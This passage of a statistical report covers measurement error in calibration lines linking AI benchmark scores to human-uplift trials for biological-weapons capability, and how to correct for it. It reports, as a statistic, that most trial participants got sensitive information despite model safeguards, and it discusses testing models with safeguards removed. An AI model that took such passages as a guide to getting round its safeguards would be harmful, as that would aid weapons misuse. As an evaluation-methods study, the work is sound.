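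They recommend fitting a statistical model to the success counts, treating each count as a draw from a binomial distribution. Counts of zero can then be used without adding a half. For a calibration line, the benchmark score would be the predictor. With few trials, such models tend to underestimate how much true effects vary and give intervals that are too narrow. Hanada and Sugimoto propose a correction for this as well.

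*Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates* (2025) keeps the usual ratio and estimates its bias by simulation. The method draws many new pairs of counts from binomial distributions, recalculates the ratio for each pair, and takes the average ratio minus the original estimate as the bias. The analyst then subtracts this bias from the original estimate. However, the simulation has to start from the observed rates, which can be far from the true rates in a small trial. One success among 20 people, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to over 20 percent.

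Trials in which nobody succeeds in either group are another problem. Meta-analysts usually leave them out, according to *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analysis* (2019). At the success rates above, this would remove about 8 percent of trials of an AI model that triples the success rate and 30 percent of trials of a model with no uplift. A developer with only five anchors can't easily spare one, and a trial with no successes still gives some evidence that the task is hard with or without AI.

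### Yes-or-no results

An analyst who does not trust the exact figures might record only whether each trial found uplift. Errors in a yes-or-no result can't be classical, because they depend on the true value. If the true answer is "yes", the only possible error is a "no", and vice versa.

*Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* describes an earlier result for the simplest case, in which the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the predictor:

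observed effect = true effect × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Suppose that 20 percent of low-scoring models and 80 percent of high-scoring ones provide uplift. If trials wrongly report uplift for 10 percent of the models that provide none and miss it for 30 percent of the models that do, they will report uplift for 22 percent of low-scoring models and 58 percent of high-scoring ones. The measured difference is therefore 36 percentage points, while the true difference is 60.

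In practice, the label often depends on statistical significance. A trial with a standard error of 0.4 shows a significant gain only if the estimated log risk ratio is at least 1.96 × 0.4 = 0.78. The estimate would fall below this value 48 percent of the time for a model with the average true uplift of 0.8, but only 4 percent of the time for a model at the harm threshold. The false-negative rate falls as capability rises, so the formula above no longer gives the right correction.

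### Null results and missing trials

Some analysts keep the measured value of a significant result but wrongly enter zero for any other. In the wet-lab trial, the main comparison was far from significant, but Hong and colleagues estimated a 78 percent probability that AI increased success on the core sequence, using a statistical model fitted to all the tasks. The result is weak evidence about uplift and should not be recorded as a measurement of zero. An analyst who also treated the zero as exact would give one of the least informative trials the greatest weight on the plot.

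Leaving out non-significant results causes a different error. The table shows the average plotted value under each practice, for trials with a standard error of 0.4 and normally distributed errors. An analyst who plotted every result as measured would get the true uplift on average.

| True uplift | Chance of a significant gain | Average if all other results become zero | Average if all other results are missing |
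|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 52% | 0.57 | 1.11 |
| 1.5 | 96% | 1.48 | 1.53 |

Entering zeros lowers the line but can change its slope in either direction. Between a true uplift of 0 and 0.5, the recorded average rises by only 0.22 instead of 0.50, so a plot of weak models would look too flat. Between 0.8 and 1.5, it rises by 0.91 instead of 0.70, because the zeros lower the average for mid-range models and leave it almost unchanged for the most capable ones. Across the whole population in the running example, the naive slope would increase from 0.024 to about 0.027.

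If the plot includes only statistically significant gains, weak models appear on it only when chance has inflated their results. A model with no true uplift would need a measured uplift of at least 0.78 to be included. This makes the line too high and much too flat. In the running example, the average measured uplift would rise from 0.8 to 1.2, and the naive slope would fall from 0.024 to about 0.011.

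Medical researchers have long had to deal with selective publication. *Copas-Heckman-type sensitivity analysis for publication bias in rare-event meta-analysis* (2024) warns that combining only published studies can lead to over-optimistic conclusions. It adds that existing methods for checking this either add 0.5 to the counts or assume that log ratios are normally distributed, so they are least reliable when successes are rare.

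For dangerous capabilities, the missing trials may instead be the ones that found the most uplift. Some experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected their studies to remain unpublished for security reasons. If no trial with a measured log risk ratio above the harm threshold of 1.5 became public, an outside analyst would see an average uplift of 0.71 instead of 0.8 and a naive slope of about 0.019 instead of 0.024. Both errors make capable models look less dangerous. A developer with access to all its own results would not have this problem, but outsiders checking its calibration line would.

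### Errors that differ between the groups

Some measurement errors differ between people with AI and people without it. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, show how much such errors can bias a trial's result. They started from a trial in which iron supplements raised pregnant women's haemoglobin, a protein in the blood, by 6.9 grams per litre, and simulated less accurate blood tests. Random error left the average estimated effect unchanged. A test that read 5 percent too high for everyone raised the estimate to 7.2. When the test read 5 percent too high only for women taking supplements, the estimate nearly doubled, to 13.3.

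The bias is so large because the 5 percent applied to the women's whole haemoglobin level, about 120 grams per litre, not just the gain from the supplements, so it added about 6 grams per litre to one side of the comparison. If the supplements had done nothing, 48 percent of the simulated trials would still have found a significant effect.

Biased grading could do the same to an uplift trial. Suppose that 5 percent of plans really succeed in both groups, but graders also pass 10 percent of the bad plans written with AI because they read well. The observed success rates would be 14.5 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, giving a log risk ratio of 1.06 when the true value is 0. For a more capable model that raises the true success rate to 20 percent, the observed rate would be 28 percent and the log risk ratio 1.72 instead of 1.39. The line would be too high everywhere but less than half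 as steep as it should be, because false passes inflate the ratio most when real successes are rare.

Grading errors can change the risk ratio even when they are equally common in both groups. If graders wrongly fail a fifth of the good plans in each group, both success rates fall by a fifth and the ratio stays the same. But wrongly passing bad plans moves the ratio toward 1. If the true rates are 3 and 9 percent and graders pass 5 percent of the bad plans in each group, the observed rates are about 8 and 14 percent, and the log risk ratio falls from 1.10 to 0.55.

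AI use in the control group also flattens the line, because it doesn't affect the result when the model gives no help but affects it more as uplift grows. If control groups used AI as often in every trial as in the wet-lab trial, the line could lose about 11 percent of its slope between no uplift and the harm threshold.

A second, more accurate measurement can remove these biases, but a larger trial does not. Nab and colleagues use a separate sample in which researchers measure each person's outcome with both the ordinary method and a better one. When the error differs between the groups, that sample has to include people who receive each treatment. For an uplift study, this would mean a small pilot that includes people with and without AI and measures everyone's results using both graders and a more reliable check, such as a laboratory instrument. A pilot with only AI users could show that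 the graders were too lenient with them, but not whether the graders were equally lenient with people who didn't have AI.

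## When benchmark and trial errors are correlated

The measurement model assumes that the benchmark error u and the anchor error v are independent. If they are positively correlated, models whose benchmark scores are too high by chance usually have overestimated uplift in their trials too, and these errors alone produce an upward slope. Noise can then create or exaggerate a relation between score and uplift, as well as hide one.

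### The missing term

Correlated errors add a term to the covariance of X and Y:

covariance of X and Y = b × variance of x + covariance of u and v

Dividing by the variance of the observed scores gives the slope:

naive slope = b × reliability ratio + (covariance of u and v) / (variance of X)

Suppose the two errors in the running example have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is 0.5 × 5 × 0.4 = 1, and the extra term is 1/125 = 0.008. This raises the naive slope from 0.024 to 0.032, above the true slope of 0.03. At an error correlation of 0.375, the extra term would exactly cancel the regression dilution, and the naive slope would happen to equal the true slope. If the benchmark had no relation to harm, an error correlation of 0.5 would still produce a naive slope of 0.008.

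The extra term matters more when the models are close in ability. If their true scores have an SD of 4 points instead of 10, the naive slope is 0.012 with uncorrelated errors and 0.036 with correlated ones. If all the models were equally capable, the plot would contain no information about b, but the fitted slope would still average 1/25 = 0.04.

Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derive the equivalent result for correlations. In this report's terms, it is

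observed correlation = √(benchmark reliability × anchor reliability) × (true correlation + (covariance of u and v) / (SD of x × SD of y))

In the running example, an error correlation of 0.5 raises the observed correlation from 0.51 to 0.69, and R-squared from 0.26 to 0.47. The benchmark would look like a much better predictor, even though neither measurement had improved. Correlated errors can even reverse the sign of a correlation, so that a true value of −0.2 would appear as about +0.06.

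Saccenti and colleagues work on measurements of substances in biological samples, where a mistake in preparing a sample can affect every substance in it similarly. Errors can also be negatively correlated. When software separates two overlapping signals whose total is fixed, an overestimate of one causes an underestimate of the other.

### Cancer screening trials

Researchers who study cancer screening also need a substitute for an outcome that is slow and expensive to measure. The National Lung Screening Trial enrolled more than 50,000 people and followed them for over seven years to show a 20 percent reduction in lung cancer deaths. A fall in late-stage diagnoses would appear sooner. To check whether it predicts a fall in deaths, researchers plot the reduction in deaths against the reduction in late-stage diagnoses across past trials and fit a line.

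Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated this procedure in *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*. Each plot had ten trials, and they repeated each simulation 100 times.

| Effect of screening in the ten trials | People per arm | True slope | Mean fitted slope | Plots with a significant slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on diagnoses or deaths | 20,000 | undefined | 0.93 | 94% |
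| 12.5% fewer late-stage diagnoses, same number of deaths | 20,000 | undefined | 0.96 | 86% |
| Varies between trials | 20,000 | 0 | 0.46 | 17% |
| Varies between trials | 100,000 | 0 | 0.12 | 7% |

In the first two rows, the true reduction in late-stage diagnoses was the same in every trial, so the data can't show how deaths change with it. The regression still found a significant slope in most plots. In the last two rows, each trial was equally likely to have any of four outcomes: no effect, fewer late-stage diagnoses only, fewer deaths only, or fewer of both. A valid test would find a significant slope about 5 percent of the time. With 100 repetitions, 17 percent is clearly too high, but 7 percent could be due to chance.

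The errors are correlated because the same patients contribute to both measurements. At the simulated rates, if screening had no effect, each arm would have about 400 late-stage diagnoses and 320 cancer deaths, with 300 of those deaths following a late-stage diagnosis. If the control arm has 20 extra late-stage cases by chance, it will also have about 15 extra deaths, so screening will appear to reduce late-stage diagnoses by 4.8 percent and deaths by 4.5 percent. The simulated rates imply a correlation of about 0.84 between the two errors. Long and colleagues prove that the correlation is positive whenever late-stage patients are more likely to die than early-stage ones in both arms.

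Larger trials help because they reduce the shared error while the true differences between trials stay the same. Weighting the trials by size would have made no difference in these simulations because all the trials in a plot were the same size.

Long and colleagues then reexamined a plot of real data from four ovarian cancer screening trials. Earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.99 between the reduction in late-stage diagnoses and the reduction in deaths, with a 95 percent interval from 0.51 to 1.00 and a slope of about 1.15. They concluded that late-stage diagnoses might be a suitable substitute for deaths in ovarian screening.

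Long and colleagues drew a 90 percent confidence region around each point to show how uncertain it was. The region's shape depends on the error correlation, which publications don't usually provide enough detail to calculate, so the researchers tried values of 0.1, 0.66 and 0.9. The 0.66 came from individual patient data in the lung trial, and the other two were meant as extremes. With all three values, the regions for two of the trials included the possibility of no effect on either outcome, and the region for a third included the possibility of no effect on deaths. The fourth trial had only 27 cancer deaths, so its region may not be accurate.

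The 0.99 is weak evidence that late-stage diagnoses predict deaths, because shared chance variation could have produced much of the pattern. Long and colleagues show that these trials provide little evidence either way, not that late-stage diagnoses are a bad substitute.

### Shared items, graders and refusals

Correlated errors could also affect a calibration line for AI models, though this is an inference from how developers build the tests, not a measured effect. The cause would usually be different, because an AI model takes the benchmark alone and the people in the uplift trial don't influence its score. The errors can still be correlated if the trial and the benchmark share questions or graders, or if the model tends to refuse requests in both.

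Benchmark and trial errors can be correlated when both use the same questions. Zhang and colleagues scored trial participants on benchmark questions that the AI models also answered alone. If a model happens to answer an unusually large number of these questions correctly, its benchmark score will be too high. Participants can copy those answers, so its measured uplift will be too high as well. The study gives only one point on a plot of uplift against benchmark score, but the problem would arise if a developer ran such a trial for each model.

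The running example gives a rough estimate of the effect. Of the 25 units of benchmark error variance, 15 come from the interaction between models and items. If the trial uses the same items and the success rate of people with AI is proportional to the model's score, each point that a model near 50 points gains by luck on the items raises the success rate by 2 percent. This adds about 0.02 to the log risk ratio. The covariance of the errors is then 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, a correlation of 0.15. This covariance raises the naive slope by 0.3/125 = 0.0024, from 0.024 to about 0.026.

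More participants would not reduce this bias, because they would all answer the same questions. Adding them would reduce the independent part of the anchor error but leave the covariance at 0.3, so the correlation would rise and the naive slope would not change. Using more questions would reduce the covariance.

Leaked questions could have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues report that a few participants found questions from two of the public benchmarks posted in full online. If more answers leak over time, newer models may score higher because they saw the answers in training, and control groups may do better because they can look the answers up. The score would then be too high and the measured uplift too low. An error correlation of −0.5 would reduce the naive slope in the running example to 0.016.

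Nutrition researchers face a problem similar to shared answer keys when they check questionnaires about people's usual diet against detailed food diaries. *Impact of the revision of a nutrient database* points out that the two are not completely independent, because researchers use the same table of food contents to calculate nutrients from both. People may also underreport what they eat in both. According to *Measurement error adjustment in essential fatty acid intake*, such shared errors make the questionnaire appear to agree with the reference method (here, the diaries) more than it should.

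*Shared graders.* If the same grader marks the benchmark and the trial, its preference for one model's style can raise both that model's score and its measured uplift. For example, if the preference adds 5 points to the model's score and raises its users' measured success rate from 20 to 25 percent, the log risk ratio rises by 0.22. That is about 0.045 per benchmark point, which is steeper than the true slope of 0.03.

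*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that language models serving as judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. They therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

The same organisation can also help build a benchmark and grade a trial. The consultancy Deloitte helped develop the two long virology tasks that Anthropic uses as automated tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Deloitte also graded an earlier Anthropic trial on acquiring biological weapons. There is no public evidence that this made the errors correlated. But if the scoring rules for both reflect the same view of what a good plan contains, a model that happens to write plans that way will do well on both.

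*Shared refusals.* A model's habitual refusals count as part of its true score x, but an inability argument concerns what the model could do if someone overcame those refusals. Relative to that capability, refusals cause errors in both the benchmark score and the uplift measured in the trial.

Suppose two models are equally capable, but one refuses a fifth of all questions, both on the benchmark and in the trial. The refusals lower its score from 60 to 48. If they also lower its users' success rate by a fifth, its log risk ratio falls by 0.22. A line through the two models' results then has a slope of about 0.019 per benchmark point, although the models differ only in their willingness to answer.

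Refusals may affect a trial less than a benchmark because people can rephrase a question or try another model. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on the long virology tasks, yet 89.6 percent of their participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Anthropic used versions of Claude Mythos Preview without harmlessness safeguards in both the automated biology tests and the virology protocol trial, which should remove most of the error that refusals would cause in both.

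### One control group for several models

Researchers can save money by comparing several AI models with one control group. Sharing a control group correlates the errors in the resulting anchors with one another, but not with the benchmark errors.

Suppose all the models on the plot share one control group, and by chance that group succeeds 20 percent more often than expected. Every measured log risk ratio is then 0.18 too low. The intercept falls by 0.18, so the line understates uplift at every score, but its slope stays the same. The slope is more precise than it would be with separate control groups of the same size, because the shared error cancels when the analyst compares models.

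*Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* gives the correlation between two comparisons that share a control group as 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of the control group relative to each treatment group, or 0.5 when all the groups are the same size. In the virology protocol trial for Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared 12 people using that model and 10 using Opus 4.6 with the same control group of six people, who had only the internet. If individual results varied equally in all three groups, the errors in the two comparisons would have a correlation of about 0.65.

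The slope is less reliable when only some models share a control group. Anthropic also included an earlier trial of Opus 4.5, which had its own control group of 11 people and gave participants four days instead of three. Suppose a similar plot has an older model at 40 points and two newer ones at 50 and 60. If the newer models share a control group that makes their uplift look 0.18 too low, the estimated slope falls by 0.009, nearly a third of its true value. Another control group might make their uplift look too high, so sharing one makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it on average.

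### Separating the errors

The most direct remedy for shared items is to use different questions for the benchmark score and the trial. Technology companies have developed this idea to learn which short-term measures predict long-term results. They usually measure both on the same customers, so if one group happens to have more enthusiastic customers, both measures rise. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that adding more experiments does not remove the resulting bias unless the experiments are also larger. One of their solutions pairs each customer's result with the effect estimated from everyone else in the same experiment, so that chance variation in one customer's behavior does not affect both numbers in the pair.

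Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, instead split the customers in each experiment randomly into two halves and estimated the short-term effect on one half and the long-term effect on the other. In a test of methods for choosing a short-term measure, the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method was 0.249 when he judged each decision on different customers and 0.562 when he used the same ones.

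For AI models, dividing a 50-item benchmark in this way would leave 25 items for the score. The error variance would double from 25 to 50, and dilution would reduce the naive slope to 0.020, which is further from the true slope than the 0.026 in the earlier example with shared items. But an analyst can estimate the reliability of the 25 items and correct for the dilution, whereas the covariance from shared items is much harder to estimate. Writing new questions for the trial would keep all 50 items in the score. As with split halves, all questions from one source should go on the same side.

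*Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* reports that the errors of AI judges from different companies are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* found correlated errors even between language models and another type of automated grader. A human expert or a laboratory instrument is therefore a better choice for grading one of the two measures, the benchmark or the trial. Instruments determined most outcomes in the wet-lab trial that Hong and colleagues ran, so the trial's errors probably have little in common with those of a virology questionnaire.

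Outside graders would also provide a third-party check. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, objects that the company disclosed none for its findings on chemical and biological weapons.

If some overlap remains, the analyst can try a range of error correlations, as Long and colleagues did. The table shows the true slope each correlation would imply for a naive slope of 0.024 and the error SDs from the running example.

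| Assumed error correlation | Implied true slope |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.040 |
| 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 |

The range of assumed correlations should reflect how the developer ran the tests. If the benchmark and the trial used separate questions and graders, and the model refused nothing, values close to zero are reasonable. If the trial reused the benchmark's questions and its AI judge, the analyst should include much higher values. Hierarchical models, which estimate the line and the errors together, can also accept an assumed error correlation. With five anchors, the slope has a standard error of 0.020, and changing the assumed correlation from 0 to 0.9 shifts the slope by less than that.

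Subtracting the shared error can make it harder for a developer to choose the best of several benchmarks. Provenzano gives an example with two candidate measures, whose true covariances with the long-term result are 1.0 and 0.8. Shared error adds 1.0 to the better candidate and 0.4 to the other, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the shared error shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the noise from having few experiments unchanged, so the analyst would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably as before.

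He then ran simulations based on 262 real experiments at the online retailer Zalando. The method ranked a pair of candidates correctly 82 percent of the time without any correction, but only 64 percent of the time with the most aggressive correction, even though he supplied the exact error covariance. This happened because the better candidates also tended to have more shared error, which may not be true of AI benchmarks. The finding also applies only to ranking. A developer who sets a cut-off score needs the size of the slope, which shared error distorts even if it helps to identify the best benchmark.

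## Correcting the calibration line

Noise in the benchmark scores flattens the slope in the running example from 0.03 to 0.024. Statisticians have several ways to correct this, but all of them need information that the calibration plot doesn't contain, usually the size of the benchmark error. If that information is wrong, the corrected line can be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

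### Dividing by the reliability ratio

The simplest correction, disattenuation, reverses the formula for regression dilution:

corrected slope = naive slope / reliability ratio

In the running example, the corrected slope is 0.024/0.80 = 0.03. The corrected line is steeper but still passes through the mean score of 50 and the mean uplift of 0.8, so its intercept falls from −0.4 to −0.7.

The corrected slope depends heavily on the reliability ratio. For a naive slope of 0.024, the true slope is 0.040 if the reliability is 0.6 and 0.027 if it is 0.9. An analyst who ran the same 50 items twice and used the correlation of 0.92 between the runs would get 0.026, because that correlation does not account for the interaction between models and items.

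Dividing by the ratio also assumes that the benchmark and anchor errors are unrelated. With an error correlation of 0.5, the naive slope is 0.032, and dividing it by 0.80 gives 0.040, which is too steep. The analyst has to subtract the covariance of the errors first:

corrected slope = (covariance of X and Y − covariance of u and v) / (variance of X − variance of u)

This gives (4 − 1)/(125 − 25) = 0.03.

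### What the points cannot show

An analyst cannot estimate the benchmark error from the plot alone when the true scores and the errors are normally distributed, however many points the plot has. Reiersøl (1950) proved this in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*.

This is because the model has more unknowns than the data can determine. If X and Y are jointly normal, five numbers fully describe their distribution: two means, two variances and a covariance. Even if the two errors are independent, the model has six unknowns: the mean and variance of the true scores, the intercept, the slope, the variance of the benchmark error, and the variance of the vertical noise (scatter plus anchor error). Many combinations of the six therefore fit the same data equally well. Every row below gives the running example's variances of 125 and 0.2725 and its covariance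 of 3.

| Slope | Variance of true scores | Variance of benchmark error | Variance of vertical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | 125 | 0 | 0.2005 |
| 0.030 | 100 | 25 | 0.1825 |
| 0.0375 | 80 | 45 | 0.16 |
| 0.060 | 50 | 75 | 0.0925 |
| 0.091 | 33 | 92 | 0 |

The first row is the naive line, calculated as if the scores were exact. The last row is calculated as if all the noise were in the scores. Even with unlimited data, an analyst without outside information could say only that the slope lies between 0.024 and 0.091.

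Outside information narrows this range. The success counts in the trials show that the anchor error alone has a variance of 0.16, so the variance of the vertical noise must be at least 0.16 and the slope can't exceed 0.0375. If the analyst also knows that the benchmark error has a variance of 25, only the second row remains.

Reiersøl found that the slope can be recovered from the points alone if the errors are normally distributed but the true scores are not. Methods based on this result use features of the data such as skewness, which are far too hard to estimate from a handful of anchor studies.

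### Deming regression

Ordinary least squares measures only the vertical distance from each point to the line. Deming regression, which clinical laboratories often use to compare two measuring instruments, allows for errors in both directions. It needs the ratio of the two error variances:

δ = variance of the vertical noise / variance of the benchmark error

The slope is then

[V_Y − δV_X + √((V_Y − δV_X)² + 4δC²)] / (2C)

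where V_X and V_Y are the variances of the observed scores and uplift values, and C is their covariance. In the running example, δ is 0.1825/25 = 0.0073, so V_Y − δV_X is 0.2725 − 0.9125 = −0.64. The slope is

[−0.64 + √(0.4096 + 0.2628)] / 6 = (−0.64 + 0.82) / 6 = 0.03

A very large δ means almost all the noise is vertical, and the formula gives the naive slope of 0.024. A δ close to zero gives 0.091, the other end of the range.

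Setting δ to 1, which is called orthogonal regression, is a bad choice for a calibration line because the slope depends on the units. The slope would be 0.024 per point with scores from 0 to 100, but the equivalent of 0.088 per point if the same scores were entered as fractions from 0 to 1. Orthogonal regression makes more sense when both measurements use the same units and are equally precise.

### Scatter in the error ratio

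Carroll and Ruppert (1996) warned in *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models* that analysts often overcorrect because they calculate δ from measurement error alone and leave out the scatter about the line.

This mistake is easy to make with a calibration line. The success counts give the anchor error and repeated testing gives the benchmark error, so an analyst could take their ratio, 0.16/25 = 0.0064, and overlook the scatter. In the running example, the scatter is so small that this hardly matters, but it matters more if AI models with the same true score differ widely in uplift. The true slope is 0.03 in every row of the next table.

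| SD of the scatter | Correct δ | Slope with correct δ | Slope with scatter left out of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0073 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 0.30 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| 0.50 | 0.0164 | 0.030 | 0.044 |

With a scatter SD of 0.5, the correction turns a slope that was 20 percent too low into one that is almost 50 percent too high. The points are further from the line than the anchor error can explain, and with the wrong δ the formula attributes part of the excess to additional noise in the scores. The slope of 0.044 implies a benchmark error with an SD of 7.6 points, so an analyst who knows from repeated testing that the SD is 5 points can tell that something is wrong.

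Dividing by the reliability ratio avoids this problem because it does not require knowing the size of the scatter. Deming regression is mainly useful when an analyst knows the ratio of the errors better than their sizes, which is unlikely for a benchmark and an uplift trial.

Other fields model the scatter explicitly. Medical researchers sometimes compare the risk in each trial's treated group with the risk in its control group. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* gives the usual equation for this, which has a separate term for differences between trials that the control group's risk does not explain.

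### Anchors of unequal precision

Basic Deming regression treats all points as equally precise. York regression uses a separate standard error for each score and each trial result, and can also allow for correlation between the two errors.

In the original method, the measurement errors explain all departures from the line, so an analyst with a calibration plot should add the scatter. The variance of a point's vertical distance from the line is then

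trial variance + scatter variance + b² × benchmark variance − 2b × covariance of the errors

*Linking early and late endpoints in adjuvant immunotherapy trials* uses this formula to relate early results of cancer trials to later survival. It fits its main model with assumed error correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

The formula contains the slope b, which the analyst doesn't know yet. York's procedure therefore starts with a rough slope, calculates the weights, estimates each point's true position from both of its measurements, and fits the line again. It repeats these steps until the slope stops changing.

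For trials with standard errors of 0.13 and 0.65, a benchmark error SD of 5 and a slope of 0.03, the variances are 0.062 and 0.468, so the more precise trial gets about 7.6 times as much weight as the other. The benchmark error adds 0.0225 to each variance, slightly more than the 0.018 it added for distances from the naive line, because these distances are measured from the true line.

Weighting alone does not remove the dilution. *Magnitude of portal pressure reduction and clinical outcomes in randomized trials*, an analysis of treatments for high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver, weighted the trials by the uncertainty in both variables and updated the weights until they stopped changing. If all trials were equally precise, these weights would be equal, and an ordinary weighted fit would give the naive slope. York's method corrects the slope because it also adjusts the horizontal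 positions of the points.

### Adding noise on purpose

Simulation extrapolation, or SIMEX, shows how the slope responds to error in the benchmark scores. It requires the variance of that error. The analyst adds random errors of known size to the observed scores, refits the line, and averages the slope over many repetitions. The analyst then repeats this with larger errors and extends the trend in the slope back to the point where the scores would have no error.

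In the running example, the observed scores already contain an error variance of 25.

| Added error variance | Total error variance | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.0240 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.0200 |
| 50 | 75 | 0.0171 |

The slope at zero measurement error has to be extrapolated, and the result depends on the curve used. A straight line fitted to these three values gives 0.027 and a parabola gives 0.029, so both leave part of the bias in place. A curve with the same form as the dilution formula gives the correct slope, 0.030.

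For a straight calibration line, SIMEX has no advantage over dividing by the reliability ratio. It is more useful for curves and other models without a simple correction formula, because the analyst only needs to be able to refit the model. The analyst still needs the right error variance. If they thought it was 15, even the best extrapolation curve would lead to 0.027.

### Replacing scores with expected true scores

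Regression calibration corrects the scores before fitting the line. The analyst replaces each observed score with the average true score of models that have that observed score:

expected true score = mean + reliability ratio × (observed score − mean)

An observed score of 65 becomes 62, and 35 becomes 38. The replacement scores have a variance of 0.8² × 125 = 80 and a covariance with uplift of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the slope is 2.4/80 = 0.03. The remaining errors are Berkson errors, which do not flatten a straight line.

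With one benchmark and equally precise scores, regression calibration gives the same result as dividing by the reliability ratio. But it can also handle scores of unequal precision. If one model took a much longer test, with an error SD of 2 points instead of 5, its reliability ratio would be 100/104 = 0.96, and its score of 65 would become 64.4.

The analyst can estimate the mean and variance of the true scores from all models that took the benchmark, including those without an uplift trial. This helps when many models have scores but few have trials, provided that the models with trials are typical of the rest. If they are not, the correction would pull their scores towards the wrong mean.

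The method is only approximate when the relation is curved. In the earlier example, uplift starts to rise at a true score of 60. A model with an observed score of 60 has an expected true score of 58, which suggests no uplift, but the average uplift at that observed score is about 0.06. The standard error from the final regression is also too small if the analyst has only a rough estimate of the ratio, because the software treats the replaced scores as known.

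### Hierarchical models

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a quicker or cheaper substitute for an outcome, such as late-stage diagnoses in place of cancer deaths. As in the screening example, researchers relate treatment effects on the outcome to effects on the surrogate. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that Daniels and Hughes developed to test whether a count of immune cells could substitute for progression to AIDS or death.

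The Daniels–Hughes model has two levels. At the first level, the two observed effects in each trial vary around the true effects, with known standard errors and a known correlation between the errors. At the second, the true effect on the outcome equals a + bx + e, as in the measurement model for AI benchmarks. The analyst enters the measurements, their standard errors and the error correlations, and the software estimates the slope, intercept and scatter together. In the Bayesian version, the analyst must also specify prior distributions, which represent how plausible different values are before the data are taken into account.

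Some researchers use a related model that also assumes the true effects on the surrogate follow a normal distribution, which lets each trial borrow information from the others. *Comparing Bayesian hierarchical meta-regression methods and evaluating the influence of priors* treats this assumption as a key distinction between methods. The Daniels–Hughes model leaves each true effect as a separate unknown, which is safer when the trials are dissimilar, as the first few anchor studies for AI models are likely to be.

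*A New Frequentist Implementation of the Daniels and Hughes Bivariate Meta‐Analysis Model* (Jackson, Sweeting and colleagues, 2025) fits the model without priors. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the values that make the data most probable. Here it underestimates the scatter, because it can shift each unknown true effect to wherever the point fits the line best. In the running example, it would put the scatter at zero even with unlimited anchors, and cause the over-correction that Carroll and Ruppert described.

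Jackson and colleagues compensate by enlarging the squared distances from the line, which would increase them by about 26 percent in the running example. They tested this on simulated sets of 20 trials. When there was real scatter, the 95 percent intervals from plain maximum likelihood contained the true slope less than 80 percent of the time in the worst cases. The adjustment raised the lowest rate to about 90 percent. Bayesian intervals contained the true slope close to 95 percent of the time, but the slope estimates were more biased.

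Jackson and colleagues also analysed 42 lung cancer trials to see whether the share of patients whose tumours shrank could stand in for survival. The error correlations were unknown, so they tried values from −0.1 to −0.9. The slope from plain maximum likelihood fell in size from −0.22 to −0.03, and the adjusted slope from −0.21 to −0.14. The Bayesian slope stayed at about −0.19. Even with 42 trials, the assumed error correlation could therefore remove most of the estimated relation under one method and barely change it under another.

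### Corrections with five anchors

Correcting the slope removes bias but makes the estimate less precise. Dividing the slope by 0.80 also divides its standard error by 0.80, which raises the standard error from 0.020 to 0.025 with five anchor studies. The corrected slope then has an expected squared error about 43 percent larger than that of the naive slope. The correction reduces the expected squared error only with more than about 26 anchor studies. A developer predicting a new model's uplift has to decide separately whether to correct the line, because the new model's score is noisy too.

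Methods that rely more on the data are even less stable. The next table shows how often each method would give a slope steeper than 0.085 (nearly three times the true value) in either direction if everything is normally distributed.

| Method, with five anchors | Chance of a slope steeper than 0.085, up or down |
|---|---|
| Naive slope | 2% |
| Naive slope divided by a known ratio of 0.80 | 5% |
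| Deming regression with the correct δ | 10% |

Deming regression does worse because it compares the spread of the uplift values with the spread of the scores, and five points give poor estimates of both. York regression has the same weakness. SIMEX and regression calibration behave more like division by a known ratio when the analyst takes the ratio or the error variance from an outside source, but they can't make up for having only five trials.

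An analyst who knows only the error variance has to estimate the reliability for the models on the plot from their observed scores. In about 6 percent of five-model samples, the variance of the observed scores would be below the error variance of 25. The estimated reliability would then be negative, and dividing by it would reverse the sign of the slope. For models closer in ability, with a true SD of 4 points, this would happen in about a third of samples.

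*The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models* (Gleser and Hwang, 1987) proves that no method can both guarantee its stated coverage for every possible reliability and give intervals with a finite average length. If the models might all have nearly the same true score, almost any slope could have produced the data, so an interval with the stated coverage sometimes has to include every possible slope.

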